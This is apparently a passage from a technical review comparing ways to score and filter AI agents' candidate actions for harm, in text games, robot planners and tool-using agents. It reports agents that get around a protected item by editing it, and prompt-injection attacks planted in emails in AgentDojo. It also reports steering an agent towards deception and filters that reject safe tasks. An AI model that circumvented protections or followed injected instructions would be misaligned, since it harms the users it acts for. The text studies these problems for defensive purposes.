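Their agent therefore learns a second estimate, M, of the harm that will follow from a scene. During training, this estimate moves towards the harm of the present act plus the discounted harm that the agent predicts for the next scene. When the agent updates its choices, it weighs this predicted harm at a price λ, which adjusts itself:

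λ ← max(0, λ + η · (M − β)).

Here β is the amount of harm the designer tolerates, and η sets how quickly the penalty for harm changes. The penalty rises when the predicted harm exceeds β. It falls when the predicted harm is below β, so the agent can occasionally take a harmful action that leads to a better outcome. The researchers let the program tune η during training because methods of this kind are sensitive to how the penalty is set.

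This approach can help with poor coverage in a way that a better norm scorer cannot, because the agent can learn to avoid scenes where its pool contains nothing good. However, it allows harm now in return for a predicted benefit later. That may suit an adventure game, but few people would want an office assistant to deceive a colleague because it expects fewer conflicts next week. The estimate also comes from labels inside the games and from harmful acts that the agent tries in training, and an agent that deals with real people cannot collect such experience safely.

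### Choosing from a fixed menu

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark by Pan and colleagues, consists of 134 text games in which the player chooses actions from a menu. Its labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, such as deception, killing and stealing, as well as power-seeking and damage to other characters' well-being. The games' writers supplied the options, so no language model proposes them.

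Pan and colleagues gave one of their agents an "artificial conscience", which applies penalties like the one in *Jiminy Cricket* during training. Mujtaba and colleagues compared it with test-time policy shaping, which leaves a trained agent unchanged and steers it only as it chooses each action. Their method mixes two sets of probabilities over the menu of actions. The first, with weight 1 − α, comes from an agent trained to earn points. The second, with weight α, comes from a classifier that detects one kind of violation, and it favours the actions least likely to involve that kind. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation and tested the method on ten games. They scaled the number of violations so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

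| Agent | Points | All violations | Violations of the targeted kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained only for points | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 109 |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | about 90 |
| Classifier alone, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | about 70 |
| Oracle | 13.1% | 82 | 34 |

The last column averages ten results, one for each kind of violation. For the mixture, the classifier and the oracle, each result comes from the agent meant to avoid that kind of violation. The first three agents were not meant to avoid any particular kind.

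At equal weights, the mixture cut violations from 162 to 100 but also cut points from 29.7% to 15.6%. Both figures are close to those of an agent choosing at random, and averaging may be the reason. Suppose a menu has four harmless options, and the agent trained for points gives the best one a probability of 0.97. The classifier scores them equally, so each gets a probability of about 0.25. At α = 0.5, the probability of the best option falls to 0.61. In menus like this, half of the agent's behaviour becomes random. A threshold or a product would leave the order of the options unchanged.

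The mixture is also too lenient on options that really are harmful. An action keeps at least 1 − α of its original probability, however low the classifier's probability for it. If the agent was certain to choose an option that involves killing, it still chooses it half the time at α = 0.5. At that setting, the agents steered against killing committed, on average, as many killings as the random agent. When the classifier alone decided, they committed half as many.

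Some of the reduction in total violations may therefore come from randomness and not from the classifier's knowledge. With α at only 0.2, violations had fallen to 106 and points to 19.2%. The agent trained for points also varied widely between games, and the researchers' viewer for inspecting its play can show it going in loops, which lengthen a game and add to the totals. A few random choices might break such loops. Mixing the same agent with purely random choices would be a useful control. The counts of targeted violations are better evidence that the classifiers work, since those counts are lower than the random agent's.

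The artificial-conscience agent committed about as many violations as the mixture at α = 0.2, but it earned 27.7% of the points instead of 19.2%. By these totals, building the penalty into training gave the better trade-off. The advantage of test-time shaping is that a developer can change the target or the weight without retraining, which takes several hours per game. However, someone can also reverse the target. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the artificial-conscience agent towards deception, its deception score rose from 98 to 162, higher than that of the agent trained only for points.

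### Why accuracy of 88.8% was not enough

The classifiers' average accuracy was 88.8%, but accuracy is misleading when most kinds of violation are rare. Killing and trespassing each appear in roughly 100 of about 20,000 options, so a classifier for either one would be more than 99% accurate if it never flagged anything. The researchers wanted to miss as few violations as possible, and the classifiers found 89.6% of them on average, but they also raised many false alarms. The average F1 score, which balances the share of violations found against the share of alarms that are correct, was only 24.4%. For killing, the published figures imply that about one alarm in nine was correct.

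The damage from a false alarm depends on the agent's other options, although Mujtaba and colleagues argue that false alarms do little damage here because they only make the agent more cautious. A false alarm on the best option sends the agent to another one, which may contain a different violation that the classifier does not look for. The unfairness classifier was the weakest, with 67% accuracy and an F1 score of 2.6%, and steering against unfairness at equal weights left that violation at the random agent's level.

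Even the oracle reduced total violations only to 82. One reason is that each oracle reads the labels for a single kind of violation, while the total counts every kind. The oracle that avoids deception cut deception to 34, but it doesn't penalize an honest threat. The games often offer a choice between a severe violation and a milder one, such as killing a guard or lying to him, so avoiding one can increase the other. In the researchers' results, killing and physical harm tended to go down when deception and spying went up.

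Some menus contain only violations, and an oracle has to pick one of them. Some points and achievements also depend on violations, so even an agent with perfect scores for every kind of harm would have to give up some of them.

It is often possible to avoid two kinds of violation at once. When the oracle had to minimise both deception and physical harm, it reduced them to about 33 and 49, close to the 34 and 43 it reached when it minimised each alone. So the limit of 82 is probably due more to the violations that the oracle ignored, and to menus without a good option, than to direct conflicts between avoiding deception and avoiding physical harm.

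### Several moral dimensions at once

A norm score with several parts can cover more kinds of harm and let a developer decide how much each one matters. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Timmerman, 2023), a bachelor's thesis named after the original paper, tried this with five values from moral foundations theory in psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The main obstacle was finding a scorer. The better of two ready-made classifiers detected only 10 of 465 morally relevant actions (2.2%) in the games' walkthroughs, so Timmerman and four fellow students labelled the actions in one game, the murder mystery *Suspect*, by hand.

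The results depended on how the agent chose commands. When it always took the command with the highest combined score, the versions that focused on care or purity did the least harm per point of progress. When it drew commands at random in proportion to exp(Q), the agent with no moral score did best. A likely reason is the small weight on morality, since a label could lower Q by at most 1. That divides a command's odds by no more than 2.7, whereas the penalty of 10 divides them by about 22,000.

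In *Patronus* (2026), Sagar extended the idea to five of the *Jiminy Cricket* games. A language model, Qwen3-14B, read the games' existing annotations and decided which of the five values each act upheld or violated. The agent then used

Q′(a) = Q(a) − 10 · Σ wᵢ · (viceᵢ − virtueᵢ),

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights, an act that violates one value loses only 2 points, which divides its odds by about seven. Splitting the penalty among five values thus makes it much milder for an act that violates only one of them.

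| Agent | Completion | Violations per percentage point of completion |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | 6.55% | 0.09 |
| CALM with the RoBERTa filter | 5.00% | 0.10 |
| *Patronus*, equal weights | 6.29% | 0.03 |

Sagar's agent did about a third as much harm as CALM and completed almost as much of the games. However, its norm scores come from annotations inside the games, so it is closer to an oracle than to the RoBERTa classifier, which judges each command from its wording. The comparison is further evidence that a scorer with access to the right labels does much better, but it doesn't show that five values work better than one. The RoBERTa filter did not reduce harm per point of completion in these five games, which suggests that its benefit in the 2021 experiments depended partly on the choice of games.

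Sagar also set the weights to match American liberals, moderates and conservatives, using survey data. The differences in behaviour were small. The agent with the liberal weights, which put the most emphasis on care, had a harm score of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the moderate weights and 0.88 for the conservative ones. The language model assigned loyalty, authority and fairness labels too rarely for their weights to have much effect, so the agents could hardly be compared on those values. Harm made up 63.5% of all the values the model assigned, while loyalty and betrayal together made up 2.4%.

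The labels were unreliable. Three runs of the language model agreed closely, but when Sagar checked 150 of the results, 19% were entirely wrong. In the game *Enchanter*, a player who tries to walk into a dangerous area gets a warning, and the language model wrongly labelled this event as an act of care. Because the formula rewards virtues as well as penalising vices, the agents gained value by heading for danger. The agent with the moderate weights did this most, and its average care score was 2.65, compared with 0.0025 when *Enchanter* was excluded.

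## Experiments with robot planners

A robot's candidate action can be physically hazardous, like wiping out a sink with an electric blender still in it, or it can break a social norm, like clearing away letters somebody is still reading. Most experiments with robot planners test only for physical hazards. SayCan, the best-known planner, has no score for either physical hazards or norm violations.

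### SayCan: what the robot can do

SayCan (2022) scores each of a robot's skills by multiplying the language model's probability for the skill by the skill's affordance. Its language model is long out of date, but later planners still use this product rule. To get the probability, the program gives the model the instruction as the start of a dialogue, such as "How would you bring me a coke can? I would: 1.", and computes how likely the skill's description is to come next. A value function computes the affordance from the camera image, and in an empty corridor it gives every "pick up" skill a low value. When told that somebody has spilled a drink, the robot finds a sponge, picks it up, brings it to the person and stops.

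To train the value function, Ahn and colleagues had people watch videos of the robot attempting a skill. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if two of three viewers agreed that the robot had done what the description said, and 0 otherwise. The viewers were not asked whether the robot should have done it, so picking up an apple from a colleague's lunch would score as well as picking one up from the office fruit bowl. SayCan has no norm score to distinguish the two.

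The researchers gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions successfully. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. The researchers also tested two versions of the planner without affordances. One chose the skill with the highest language-model probability, and the other let the model write freely and matched each step to the most similar skill on the list.

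| Version | Correct plans, all 101 instructions | Correct plans, 11 instructions that depend on the current state |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 84% | 64% |
| Language-model probability alone | 67% | 18% |
| Free text matched to a skill | 74% | 36% |

In these planning results, affordances roughly halved the failure rate, from 33% to 16%, although Ahn and colleagues write that they nearly doubled performance. Much of the gain came from instructions such as "Put the coke on the counter", given at different stages of completion, where the right next step depends on what the robot has already done. When the instructions used plain, structured wording, the language model alone planned as well as SayCan did (93%). A second score seems to help most when it adds information that the generator lacks, and this is probably true of a norm score too.

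About 65% of SayCan's errors came from the language model and 35% from the affordances. On the longest tasks, most failures came from choosing "done" too early, for instance after bringing only one of two objects. A norm score might make this worse by favouring inaction. It also couldn't lead the robot to ask "Is this yours?", because the skills that Ahn and colleagues describe are all physical, such as picking things up, opening drawers and driving to the counter.

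### Grounded Decoding: a safety rule inside the product

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, applied the product to single tokens instead of whole skills. At each step the program chooses the token w_n with the largest value of

p_LM(w_n | instruction, text so far) · p_G(w_1 … w_n | scene).

The first factor is the language model's probability for the token. The second, the grounding function, scores the partly written command against the scene. When the command is complete, the robot executes it and the program starts on the next one. Because commands don't come from a fixed list, the robot can receive any command the model can write. The derivation needs independence assumptions similar to those of the product rule for whole actions.

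On tabletop tasks, SayCan's method succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the token-by-token method and 60% for that method with beam search. But SayCan's method scores every skill in full, so it used about 114 times as many tokens as the simplest token-by-token version, and it needs more tokens as the number of skills grows.

The grounding function can be a product of several scores, and one of these was a safety score set by a keyword rule. The researchers had declared knives and red boxes hazardous, so a command containing "red" or "knife" scored close to 0 and any other command scored 1. A score that low works as a veto unless every alternative is also forbidden or has a negligible score.

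Huang and colleagues used the rule in three simulated box-packing tasks, with 20 runs of each. The language model alone succeeded in 5%, 5% and 20% of runs, and with grounding it succeeded in 100%, 75% and 100%. The safety rule was never tested by itself, because every grounded run also used affordances and one task added a score for the user's preferred objects. To isolate the rule's effect, the researchers would have needed runs with affordances and no safety score. The ungrounded model got no information about what was on the table, so it may have failed by naming objects that weren't there rather than by reaching for a knife. The researchers reported success rates but not how often the robot handled a forbidden object.

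The rule is crude and covers only physical hazards. It would block "put the knife in the drawer", which may be the safest thing to do with a knife, but allow "put the glass on the edge of the table". The second command also shows a problem with scoring token by token. The word "knife" comes early enough for the program to pick another object, but if the danger lies in where the object goes, the score can't drop until the end of the command, after the program has chosen the glass. Beam search reduces this problem.

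### AutoRT: written rules for the generator and the filter

AutoRT is a later system from a team that overlapped with SayCan's. Its robots propose their own tasks in order to collect training data. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, ran it for seven months in four office buildings, with more than 20 robots working at once at the peak, and recorded 77,000 attempts. For each attempt, the system works as follows:

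1. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes what the robot's camera shows and names five objects.
2. A language model proposes a list of tasks. Its prompt contains a "robot constitution", a set of written rules.
3. A second prompt asks a language model to go through the list. For each task, it either picks a way to carry it out (a human operator, a scripted grasp or a learned controller) or gives a reason to reject it.
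4. The program draws one of the accepted tasks at random.

The constitution has general rules adapted from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Its safety rules discourage tasks that involve people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. Other rules describe the robot's limits, such as having only one arm. The judgment in step 3 therefore covers both hazards and feasibility. There is no task score because any acceptable task yields useful data.

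The researchers labelled all 259 tasks proposed in a sample of 64 scenes.

| | Kept | Dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and feasible | 200 | 28 | 228 |
| Unsafe or infeasible | 14 | 17 | 31 |

The filter raised the share of suitable tasks from 88% to 93%. It caught 55% of the unsuitable tasks but rejected more suitable tasks than unsuitable ones. The researchers deliberately preferred too many rejections to too few. Losing suitable tasks matters little when the robot only needs something to do, but it would matter more if a user had asked for a particular task. The labels don't separate dangerous tasks from impossible ones, so it is unclear how many of the 14 could have hurt anybody.

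All 14 were tasks meant for human operators, who refused to carry them out. Ahn and colleagues attribute these errors to their demand for variety in the prompt for operator tasks, which included lines such as "none of these tasks should be simple pick and place". Variety raises coverage only if some of the unusual proposals are good, and here it also produced bad ones that the filter missed.

A second test used five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, such as lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. The researchers varied the prompts for both steps. Each cell shows how many of the tasks were safe and feasible.

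| Prompt for proposing tasks | Before filtering | After a filter without the rules | After a filter with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 43 (26%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Neutral, no rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Includes the constitution | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

Asking a language model to filter tasks without giving it the constitution's rules did not improve safety. With the rules, the filter removed most of the bad tasks, whichever prompt had produced them, but it could not add good ones. After filtering, the neutral prompt left 8 good tasks across all five scenes, compared with 25 when the generator was also given the rules. Including the rules in the generator's prompt raised the share of good proposals almost fourfold.

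The filter also caught a smaller share of the better generator's mistakes. It rejected 34 of the 36 bad tasks that came from the prompt asking for unsafe ones, but only 10 of the 15 that came from the constitutional prompt. (The published fraction for the second is 26 of 39, which doesn't fit the other counts.) A generator given the rules may make only subtler mistakes, and the same model may well miss them again when it applies the same rules as a filter. The samples are small and come from five scenes, so the exact rates mean little.

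A robot with a user waiting also needs something to do when the filter rejects every proposed action. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) describes one solution, for a system with no language model or norm score. A learned function estimates whether the robot can reach the requested goal without a physical failure, such as a collision or a dropped object. If it can't, and the possible goals form a continuous range, such as places to drive to, the program samples 100 alternatives near the request and offers the user the closest one that passes. If none pass, it doubles the variance and samples again. Jeong and colleagues rarely needed this wider search. A designer could do something similar with a language model by raising the temperature or asking for a different kind of action only after the filter has rejected the whole first pool.

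### EMBGuard: judging an action in its scene

Keyword rules and text descriptions miss hazards that depend on how objects are arranged. For example, watering a plant is normally harmless but becomes dangerous if there is a power strip underneath it. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, trained a separate model to check for such hazards before a robot acts. The model takes a picture of the scene and one candidate action in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe. For unsafe actions, it also describes the hazard and assigns it to one of seven kinds of physical risk (fire, electricity, slips and falls, cuts, crushing, contamination and toxic chemicals). These categories don't cover non-physical harms, such as the invasion of privacy in reading somebody's diary.

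The training data began with about 2,400 risky scenarios, which people and a language model wrote together. The researchers then made controlled changes to the scene or the action. For example, when a scenario had a robot watering a plant near a power strip, they had the robot move the strip instead, which is safe. They also removed the strip, which makes the watering safe, or added a second hazard that a different action would trigger. An image generator drew the scenes, and a language model checked that each picture showed the intended arrangement. This gave 15,100 pairs of an image and an action, about half of them risky. Because the same action can be risky in one scene and safe in another, a model trained on these pairs can't succeed by learning that "water the plant" is a dangerous phrase.

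Choi and colleagues fine-tuned two small EMBGuard models, with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on 329 photographs of real rooms. The larger one gave the right verdict 54.3% of the time, up from 47.3% before training. GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%. But 179 of the 329 cases were risky, so always answering "unsafe" would have scored 54.4%. On held-out synthetic images, the larger EMBGuard model scored 71.2%, compared with 63.8% for always answering "unsafe". Four people who judged a sample of 40 of the photographs were right 85.6% of the time, so the task is not hopelessly ambiguous. The commercial models are from 2025, and current ones may do better.

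Accuracy also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed risks. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 83.3% of the harmless cases risky, so as a filter it would have rejected most of the harmless candidates in a pool. The researchers present EMBGuard as the more balanced judge, and their tests in a household simulator partly support this. They used 59 tasks, each with one risky step in an otherwise safe plan. The larger EMBGuard passed 61.5% of the safe steps, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro (42.8%) but fewer than GPT-5.1 (71.0%). If errors at different steps were independent, a judge with a 61.5% pass rate would let a plan with five safe steps through without a false alarm only about 9% of the time.

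EMBGuard's explanation can help the planner write a better candidate, which a score alone can't do. In one of the simulated tasks, the robot is about to wipe a sink that has an electric blender in it. A filter could only reject the action, but a planner told about the blender can have the robot move it to the countertop before wiping the sink.

Choi and colleagues tested this by giving three planners the output of various safety judges at the risky step. They measured whether each planner's next action matched the fix human annotators had written.

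| Information given to the planner | Next action matched the fix |
|---|---|
| Right kind of risk, right hazard | 90.4% |
| Wrong kind of risk, right hazard | 78.5% |
| Right kind of risk, wrong hazard | 58.6% |
| Both wrong | 28.4% |

The test ends after one action, and the published results don't report whether the robots went on to finish their tasks safely. The groups may also differ in difficulty, since a hazard that is easy for the judge to name is probably easy for the planner to deal with. The best case was uncommon in the simulator, where the larger EMBGuard named the right hazard in only 23.4% of the steps it flagged and the right kind of risk in 40.4%. If those rates applied to the risky steps here, the figures in the table would imply a matching action about half the time.

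The model also depends on the camera image, so it misses a lit stove outside the frame. The researchers did not test it on a physical robot.

### Social norms and competing values

Some robot researchers worked on social checks well before language models were used as planners. In *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016) proposed that a robot compare each planned action with up to three similar situations in its memory. The robot goes ahead if the closest match is acceptable; otherwise, it changes the plan and checks again.

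In one example, a robot plans to bring somebody a knife for cutting a tomato. The plan most closely matches a scene in which one person surprises another from behind and hits them with a baseball bat, so the robot adds a warning before it approaches. The revised plan most closely matches a scene in which a cook calls out while carrying a hot pan past colleagues, and it passes. The warning hardly changes the physical risk, but the approach no longer looks like a threat.

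Sarathy and colleagues worked through this one case and ran no experiment. The narrow margin between the two closest scenes suggests that such a check could be fragile. The baseball-bat scene had a similarity of 0.4465, and the next closest, a pleasant surprise with a bunch of flowers, had 0.4285. If the order had been reversed, the robot would have walked up with the knife unannounced.

The companion-robot study by Xu and colleagues, which also tested social norms, suggested that a norm score can rule out bad actions but still be a poor predictor of what people want. This is especially likely when several actions are acceptable for different reasons.

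*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 8,707 household scenes with computer-generated pictures and about seven candidate actions per scene. In one scene, a woman is crouching against a hallway wall, crying, and there is water on the floor. The robot could clean up the water before anybody slips, or it could try to comfort her. A language model wrote the likely reactions of the people affected, and each action's label names the value that those reactions point to. Automatic checks removed actions that were infeasible or overlooked a major safety concern. The remaining options are mostly decent, so the benchmark tests social judgment rather than detection of hazards.

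Suppose a norm scorer gives cleaning the floor 0.92 and comforting the woman 0.90. Both pass any sensible threshold. Under the product rule, the task score then mostly determines the choice, and it will favour cleaning if the robot's task is to keep the house tidy. Ranking by norm score alone also favours cleaning, but the 0.02 gap reflects how the scorer weights safety against kindness, and the residents may weigh them differently. A more accurate scorer would not help, because there is no single correct score to predict. This is an inference from Han and colleagues' scenes, as they did not test a norm scorer.

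One study tested how ten vision-language models choose between actions. When not told which value to prioritise, the models tended to favour actions that protected people's physical safety or fitted in with their routines, and they chose privacy-protecting actions less often. The researchers then told each model which value to put first. When its usual choice already served that value, the model picked a correct action 65% to 80% of the time. When its usual choice served a different value, it was correct only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice.

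The models failed partly because they misjudged which value an action served. But even when they identified the value correctly, they followed conflicting instructions only 16% to 29% of the time. So a household that told such a planner to put privacy first would often see no difference. Most of these were small open models. After Han and colleagues fine-tuned one of the smallest on the benchmark, its accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 18% to 78%.

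It seems better for an agent that scores candidate actions to judge physical hazards separately from values such as privacy. The agent can first use a threshold to remove physically hazardous actions, because hardly any household would put privacy ahead of preventing a fire. It could then score the remaining actions separately on each value, using weights the household sets, or it could ask the household.

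None of this helps if the pool contains only one kind of action. Every model in this test chose from a prepared list. A planner that writes its own candidates and has the same leaning towards safety and routine might seldom propose the private option. Han and colleagues built their lists by drawing up 17 values from earlier research on household robots, having a language model write one action for each, and filtering the results. A robot planner could get more varied candidates the same way, by naming a different value in each request.

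## Experiments with software agents that use tools

A software agent can delete a file or pay the wrong person with a tool call that looks routine, so researchers seldom test agents on real accounts. Many use ToolEmu, a test bed in which a language model simulates the tools' outputs. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolEmu's 144 cases, which cover 36 sets of tools, including bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. The simulator has a description of what could go wrong and steers the case towards it. Another language model then rates the agent's safety and helpfulness from the record. As in the meeting-room example, nobody intends harm, and the danger lies in how the agent carries out the task.

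### LCO: constraints, a pool and a search

Wan and colleagues designed LCO for agents that cause harm because they push too hard towards a goal. In one of their examples, a user asks for the deletion of every to-do item with "Test" in its title. One item is protected, and an ordinary agent tries to change its status to get around the protection. LCO adds several steps to such an agent:

1. Before the task starts, the model writes three to five safety constraints, such as "do not delete protected files", and the program adds them to the request.
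2. At each step of the task, the model samples several actions, five by default.
3. GPT-4o rates the safety of each one.
4. The model combines highly rated actions into new ones and rewrites the worst, using a different tool.
5. GPT-4o reads the old and new candidates and picks the safest and most effective. If all of them are clearly unsafe, the agent stops.

Wan and colleagues contrast this search with "blind" resampling, in which a program rejects an unsafe action and samples again from the same distribution. If nearly all of the generator's proposals are deletions, most new proposals will be too. A rewrite that must use a different tool can produce an action the generator would rarely have sampled. In the meeting-room case, it could replace a cancellation in the calendar with a message to the colleague.

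A different tool isn't always better, however. The rewriting prompt suggests moving from "delete" to "edit", and the ordinary agent did the same when it tried to edit the protected item. So the search still needs a good selector.

The table shows the share of ToolEmu runs that GPT-4 graded as having harmful side effects or attempts to cause them. Helpfulness scores, out of 10, are in brackets. The safety-first prompt is an instruction to put safety above the task. The self-checking agent checks each of its actions and tries again if it classifies one as unsafe.

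| Agent's model | Ordinary agent | Safety-first prompt | Self-check | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7% (6.2) | 7.0% (8.4) | 9.9% (4.6) | 7.0% (6.2) |
| GPT-4 | 22.2% (7.6) | 16.2% (7.6) | 7.0% (4.2) | 7.0% (7.3) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5% (6.7) | 17.4% (7.5) | 16.7% (4.4) | 4.2% (7.1) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 33.1% (6.2) | 14.6% (7.7) | 9.8% (4.4) | 6.3% (6.4) |

LCO had the lowest rate of harm, or tied for it, with every model. With GPT-3.5, the safety-first prompt matched LCO on harm without using a pool of candidate actions, and it scored higher on helpfulness. With GPT-4, self-checking matched LCO on harm but made the agent much less helpful. The helpfulness score reflects more than task success, because the grading prompt also rewards justified refusals and marks down unsafe behaviour.

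Self-checking is the closest of these methods to resampling, but the agent sees its own objection before it tries again. The experiments don't show whether searching beats resampling, because they didn't include an agent that drew as many candidates as LCO without combining or rewriting any. All four models are also old, and a current model may propose fewer harmful actions.

Wan and colleagues also had agents rewrite tweets repeatedly to attract more attention. With GPT-4, toxicity tended to rise over the rounds in 76% of runs, and LCO cut this to 37%. With LCO, the figures were 46% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Llama, close to the 50% that random variation alone would produce. These percentages don't show how toxic the tweets were.

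### Constraints, search and the size of the pool

Wan and colleagues tested the constraints and the search separately on ToolEmu, but their two tables disagree about the full method.

| Method | Harm, GPT-3.5 | Harm, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints only | 7.1% | 2.1% |
| Search only | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Full LCO, in this test | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Full LCO, in the main results | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The two tables give identical helpfulness scores for full LCO and conflict only in its harm rates. If the lower rates are right, combining the parts works best, although for GPT-4 this means one harmful run in 144 instead of three or four. If the higher rates are right, combining the parts adds nothing with GPT-3.5 and does worse than either part alone with GPT-4. In both cases, each part alone removed most of the ordinary agent's harm.

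A further test varied the number of sampled actions.

| Agent | Harm | Helpfulness | Tokens per task | Model calls per task | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.8% | 6.7 | 1,030 | 4.6 | 2.6 s |
| LCO, pool of 1 | 8.6% | 6.4 | 2,010 | 8.2 | 4.5 s |
| LCO, pool of 3 | 4.4% | 6.5 | 4,890 | 24.4 | 9.3 s |
| LCO, pool of 5 | 4.3% | 6.7 | 6,830 | 34.5 | 12.5 s |

The percentages are consistent with a test of about 70 tasks, with harm in 13 for the ordinary agent and in 6, 3 and 3 for LCO with one, three and five candidates. Harm fell by more than half even when LCO had only one sampled action to accept, rewrite or reject. The written constraints probably account for most of that reduction. Going from one candidate to three avoided about three more harmful runs, which could be chance, and going to five used 40% more tokens for no clear gain. This levelling off is mathematically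 expected when extra samples mostly repeat earlier ones.

More rounds of combining and rewriting didn't help consistently either. With GPT-3.5, the harm rate went from 6% to 4% and then to 8% as the number of rounds grew. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of different actions available at each step.

### Larger pools with current models

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) varied the pool size in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, using much newer models, but they selected actions for progress instead of low harm. Their agents work in a computer terminal. At each step, the generator writes N candidate actions, and a stronger model reads the list and picks the one most likely to advance the task.

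| Generator | Tasks solved, N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |

Two candidates gave about the same results as one. With four or eight candidates, agents took 40% to 50% fewer steps than the ordinary agent but used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens. The extra computation took time, and the share of Qwen's runs that hit the eight-hour limit rose from 2.0% to 4.4%.

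Kimi-K3, one of the two selectors, solves about 88% of these tasks when it acts as the agent. When the selectors chose among Qwen's proposals, the success rate rose only to about 55%. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the generator's abilities limit the gains, although the selectors may also have misjudged some of the proposed steps.

Selecting for progress did not clearly change how often the agents took risky actions. On 36 of the harder tasks, a language-model judge flagged risky actions in 10% of Qwen's ordinary runs and 3% of its runs with selection. For K2-Horizon, the rate was 3% without selection and 4% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

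The selectors also favoured longer actions that chained several commands. This saves steps but could make norm scoring harder, because the scorer has to accept or reject the whole action even when it combines a useful edit with a careless deletion. The selection prompt in *Agent-Editing World Model* likewise has the model judge an action with several tool calls as a unit.

A system can also intervene before the agent proposes anything. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) ranks the tools shown to an agent by relevance and risk, using risk labels for 6,108 tools. An agent that never sees a deletion tool is unlikely to propose a deletion. But a single risk label for a calendar tool can't distinguish cancelling one's own booking from cancelling a colleague's, and hiding the tool would prevent both.

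### Stopping, or trying again with a reason

Telling an agent when to stop takes far less computation than generating a pool of candidate actions. Bonagiri and colleagues gave 12 models a prompt that required them to quit a ToolEmu task if they could not rule out bad consequences or if they needed more information. A researcher who knew nothing about ToolEmu wrote the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03. Only mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17.

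The effect depended on the model. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. GPT-5 quit 12%, and its score rose from 1.78 to 2.11. Llama 3.1 70B quit 8%, and its score hardly changed. Claude's helpfulness score also barely changed, which Bonagiri and colleagues take as a sign that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. ToolEmu contains only risky cases, so its results don't show how often the same prompt would interrupt ordinary work. A method that needs several candidate actions per step should at least do better than this prompt.

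When a checker flags a proposed action, an agent can use the checker's explanation to propose a different one instead of stopping. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a checker on about 2,200 labelled tool calls and tested it on about 7,200 others. The checker reads the user's request, the history and the next proposed call. It outputs a short analysis, labels whether the request is harmful and whether the call follows an attacker's instruction, and rates the call as safe, controversial or unsafe. The agent proposes one call at a time and reads this output before trying again, so the feedback can change its next proposal.

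Mou and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, such as banking, in which emails and other data contain planted instructions. They compared the method with a system that stops the task when the same checker detects an attack.

| Response to a warning | GPT-4o: successful attacks | GPT-4o: tasks completed | Qwen2.5-14B: successful attacks | Qwen2.5-14B: tasks completed |
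|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 56.2% | 26.9% | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Stop | 1.0% | 20.8% | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Feedback and another try | 1.2% | 42.8% | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Giving the agent feedback prevented nearly as many attacks as stopping it did, and the agents completed far more of the users' tasks. The system that stops the agent also filters incoming text, so the two systems differ in more than how they respond to a warning. The quality of the checker also mattered. When Mou and colleagues used two other models as the checker, the GPT-4o agent completed 24.9% and 22.4% of its tasks, fewer than with no checker.

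Much of the benefit seems to come from the explanation. On another set of attacks, the share that succeeded against the Qwen agent fell from 86.5% to 7.0% when the agent read the checker's full output, but only to 26.0% when it saw just the rating. Robot planners similarly chose better actions when EMBGuard named the right hazard. Even a rating alone gives the agent some information, so this comparison does not test explanations against blind resampling. A fair test would give both methods the same number of attempts and tell only one of the agents why its last action failed.

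An agent's review of its own actions is less dependable. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested this in *SafeAgent* (2025) on 50 risky situations derived from ToolEmu. Llama-3.1-70B chose a safe action 20% of the time without a review and 46% with one. GPT-4o's rate fell from 35% to 26% with a review, though the drop could be due to chance. Fine-tuning Llama on examples of safe actions raised its rate to 64%, so changing the proposals helped more than reviewing them. However, GPT-4o judged the actions in both the training data and the test, so Llama may have partly learned what GPT-4o accepts.

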